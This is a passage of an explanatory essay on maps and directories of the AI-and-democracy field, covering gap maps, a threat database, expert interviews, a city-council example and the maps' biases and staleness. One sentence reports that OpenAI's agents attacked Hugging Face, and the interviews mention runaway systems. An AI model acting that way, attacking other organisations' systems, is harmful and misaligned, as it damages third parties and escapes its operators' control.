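A map of the field should include gaps like Rappler's trouble transcribing discussions in Philippine languages. The news organisation could not fix speech recognition itself, but a software developer looking for a useful problem might.

It is hard to describe a gap precisely enough that people can tell when it has closed. One page of an undated prototype, *Our Platforms for Civic Engagement and Democratic Decision-Making*, lists limited surveys, insecure voting and uninformative tools for deliberation. A related page, *Tools for Deliberative Democracy*, lists 17 resources, including research on training language models to find agreement among people with different preferences. These pages could help a newcomer, but neither describes gaps that precisely. A better entry might set a target, such as recruiting 500 people representative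 of a city's population within two weeks for less than $20,000. A team could then show that it had met the target.

Other organisations have mapped related areas. The Living Library describes a map of open-source AI by the organisation Current AI, which calls the existing work robust but "fragmented, duplicative". The map is meant to show where people should build new tools, improve existing ones or open them up. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* set out what people could build, research and fund in 2024.

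### Reviews of evidence

In 2026 Power for Democracies, a non-profit concerned with where to direct limited resources to protect democracy, produced a review of work on threats from AI. According to The Living Library's *AI and democracy*, the non-profit's team spent six weeks on the literature and chose ten leading frameworks that classify these threats. The team combined them in a public database of 144 threats, 103 strategies for dealing with them and 44 other opportunities to strengthen democracy. The sources range from the Brennan Center's work on American elections to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

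The team linked each entry to the aspects of democracy it affects, so a donor who cares about accountable government can find the relevant threats and responses. But the frameworks mostly record what experts worry about or recommend. A strategy's inclusion in the database is not evidence that it works, and a count of 144 threats doesn't show which matter most. Several frameworks may include the same threat because it is serious or because their writers read the same papers.

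The interviews by Shevin and colleagues reveal more about priorities. Three gaps came up repeatedly: public agencies and civil society groups lack technical staff, AI companies set most of the measures used to judge AI, and a few firms control the chips, data and computing power that AI requires.

Shevin and colleagues also consider which problems are new. Where AI mainly automates discrimination or monopoly, they think stronger enforcement of existing law may be enough. Where it enables autonomous coordination or persuasion on a large scale, governments may need new forms of oversight. One interviewee pointed out that people have always governed those who act for others by granting them narrow authority, stating whose interests they represent, and arranging independent expert oversight. The interviewee thought these practices were socially ordinary, but that building any of them into AI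 tools would require fundamental technical changes.

The interviews took place in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the 40 interviewees focused on nearer-term risks, and fewer than 10 per cent gave priority to superintelligent or runaway systems. The group included no venture capitalists and only a few people aligned with the Trump administration. Their agreement is therefore a poor guide to what the people with the most power over AI would accept.

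### A city looks for help

Suppose a city council wants residents to decide whether it may use an AI system to choose which rented homes to inspect. An official starts with the Civic Tech Field Guide and within an hour has found three useful resources. The City AI-Policy Toolkit has templates, examples and checks for local governments. The People's Panel for AI in Manchester educates residents so that they can influence AI projects, and she can call its organisers. She also finds the paper on the Democracy Levels and learns from it that she wants a process at L3, where the council must follow the residents' decision.

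But the description of the Manchester panel is one sentence long. It doesn't include what the panel cost, whether residents could reject a system or whether anybody followed their advice. Meta's advisory forums appear in the same listing, and the descriptions don't show which projects had the power to decide and which only gave advice, so the official would have to find that out for herself.

The Gap Map is more useful for planning the process. The qualities it covers would prompt her to ask whether the panel will include enough tenants, whether its members will learn how often the system makes mistakes, and whether organised landlords could manipulate the result. She could also use it to look for weaknesses in existing tools. To run the panel, however, she would need people and software. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *For policymakers* page lists process design among the foundation's services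 to governments. The foundation's *Capacity-building* page describes a programme that gives organisations access to deliberation software, and groups in which facilitators share what they have learned.

Other maps would help with other parts of the task. The directory by Shevin and colleagues includes the GovAI Coalition, through which members from more than 900 American public agencies share resources and standards. Mushkani discusses the public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam, which describe the algorithms each city uses and let residents comment. Residents need to know an inspection system exists before they can decide anything about it. But Mushkani's atlas labels only three of its 131 projects "co-governance", probably the category closest to what the city wants.

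To make the panel's decision binding, the council has to promise to follow it, and a map of the field can't replace that promise. The council's lawyers have to check whether it may legally hand over the decision.

### Do maps change anything?

There seems to be no published evidence that any of these maps has redirected a grant or prevented anyone from duplicating a project. Mushkani says the atlas can help people find related work and reduce duplication, but has not yet tested it in formal user studies. The AI & Democracy Foundation's map could plausibly influence funding, because the foundation both maintains it and, according to its *For funders* page, advises philanthropists and coordinates funding programmes. However, the page lists no grant that changed as a result.

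A foundation could test fairly cheaply whether maps of the field are useful. It could send a map to a random half of its applicants before they wrote their proposals. Reviewers who didn't know which applicants had received the map could then count how many proposals in each half repeated existing work. More simply, the foundation could record, for each grant, whether a map had changed the decision.

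A map of the field that cost $50,000 a year to maintain would pay for itself if it prevented just one wasted $100,000 grant, the size of OpenAI's grants, every two years. But a map can also cause the duplication it is meant to prevent, if every foundation consults it and funds the gap at the top. A good map therefore has to show who is already working on each gap.

Some of the funders' difficulties come from disagreement rather than a lack of information. If one foundation fears runaway AI and another considers it a distraction, knowing each other's plans won't bring them together. Several people interviewed by Shevin and colleagues didn't want funders to force the field into agreement. One said that too much emphasis on collaboration had produced groupthink and reduced the money going to good recipients.

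Maps also do little about the hidden information that troubles AI safety most, because they collect what organisations have already made public.

### Old entries and the keeper's choices

Entries go out of date quickly. The Senate bill in the Civic Tech Field Guide, for example, lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Meta's first forum on generative AI appears twice under different names, and in one description Meta is still releasing the results "today", more than two years after it did so. Mushkani has end dates for only 29 of the 131 projects, so it is hard to tell how long such projects usually last.

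The records in Mushkani's atlas also rely on pages from 107 web domains, many of which may not last. Mushkani's answer is to publish dated releases and archive the data behind each one, so that researchers can return to the version they used. Readers can also dispute an entry, add a comment without overwriting it, or ask the maintainers to remove sensitive information. These arrangements are sensible, but they need continued funding for the people who run them.

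Which projects count as part of the field depends on who maps it. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. Communities elsewhere may be less active, or may document their work in other languages. The counts also depend on classification. The atlas lists 48 projects under the United States and Canada but only 38 under North America, possibly because it counts separately the projects that span several regions.

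The AI & Democracy Foundation favours representative deliberation, such as citizens' assemblies, and the current Gap Map concentrates on it. A reader who thinks trade unions or courts are better checks on AI companies would probably draw a different map. The Collective Intelligence Project admits that its roadmap leaves out the role of stronger labour movements, and invites readers to point out other omissions.

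The foundation's staff include Andrew Konya, who worked on Collective Dialogues, and Flynn Devine, who worked on Recursive Public. They know from experience where the tools fail, which is a good reason to trust their list of gaps. But the foundation also has an interest in the subject, because it advises funders on filling the gaps it identifies and offers services that help to fill them. Although there is no sign that this has distorted the map, a funder should get a second opinion.

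One catalogue of work on AI and democracy rotates its editors to limit such influence. Anyone can submit an entry. Editors serve renewable three-month terms, work one to four hours a week, and promise to set aside their own affiliations. Rotation makes it harder for one organisation to control the catalogue. But the standard for entry may shift every few months, and because the catalogue seeks editors who are already well connected, new editors may overlook the same people as the old ones.
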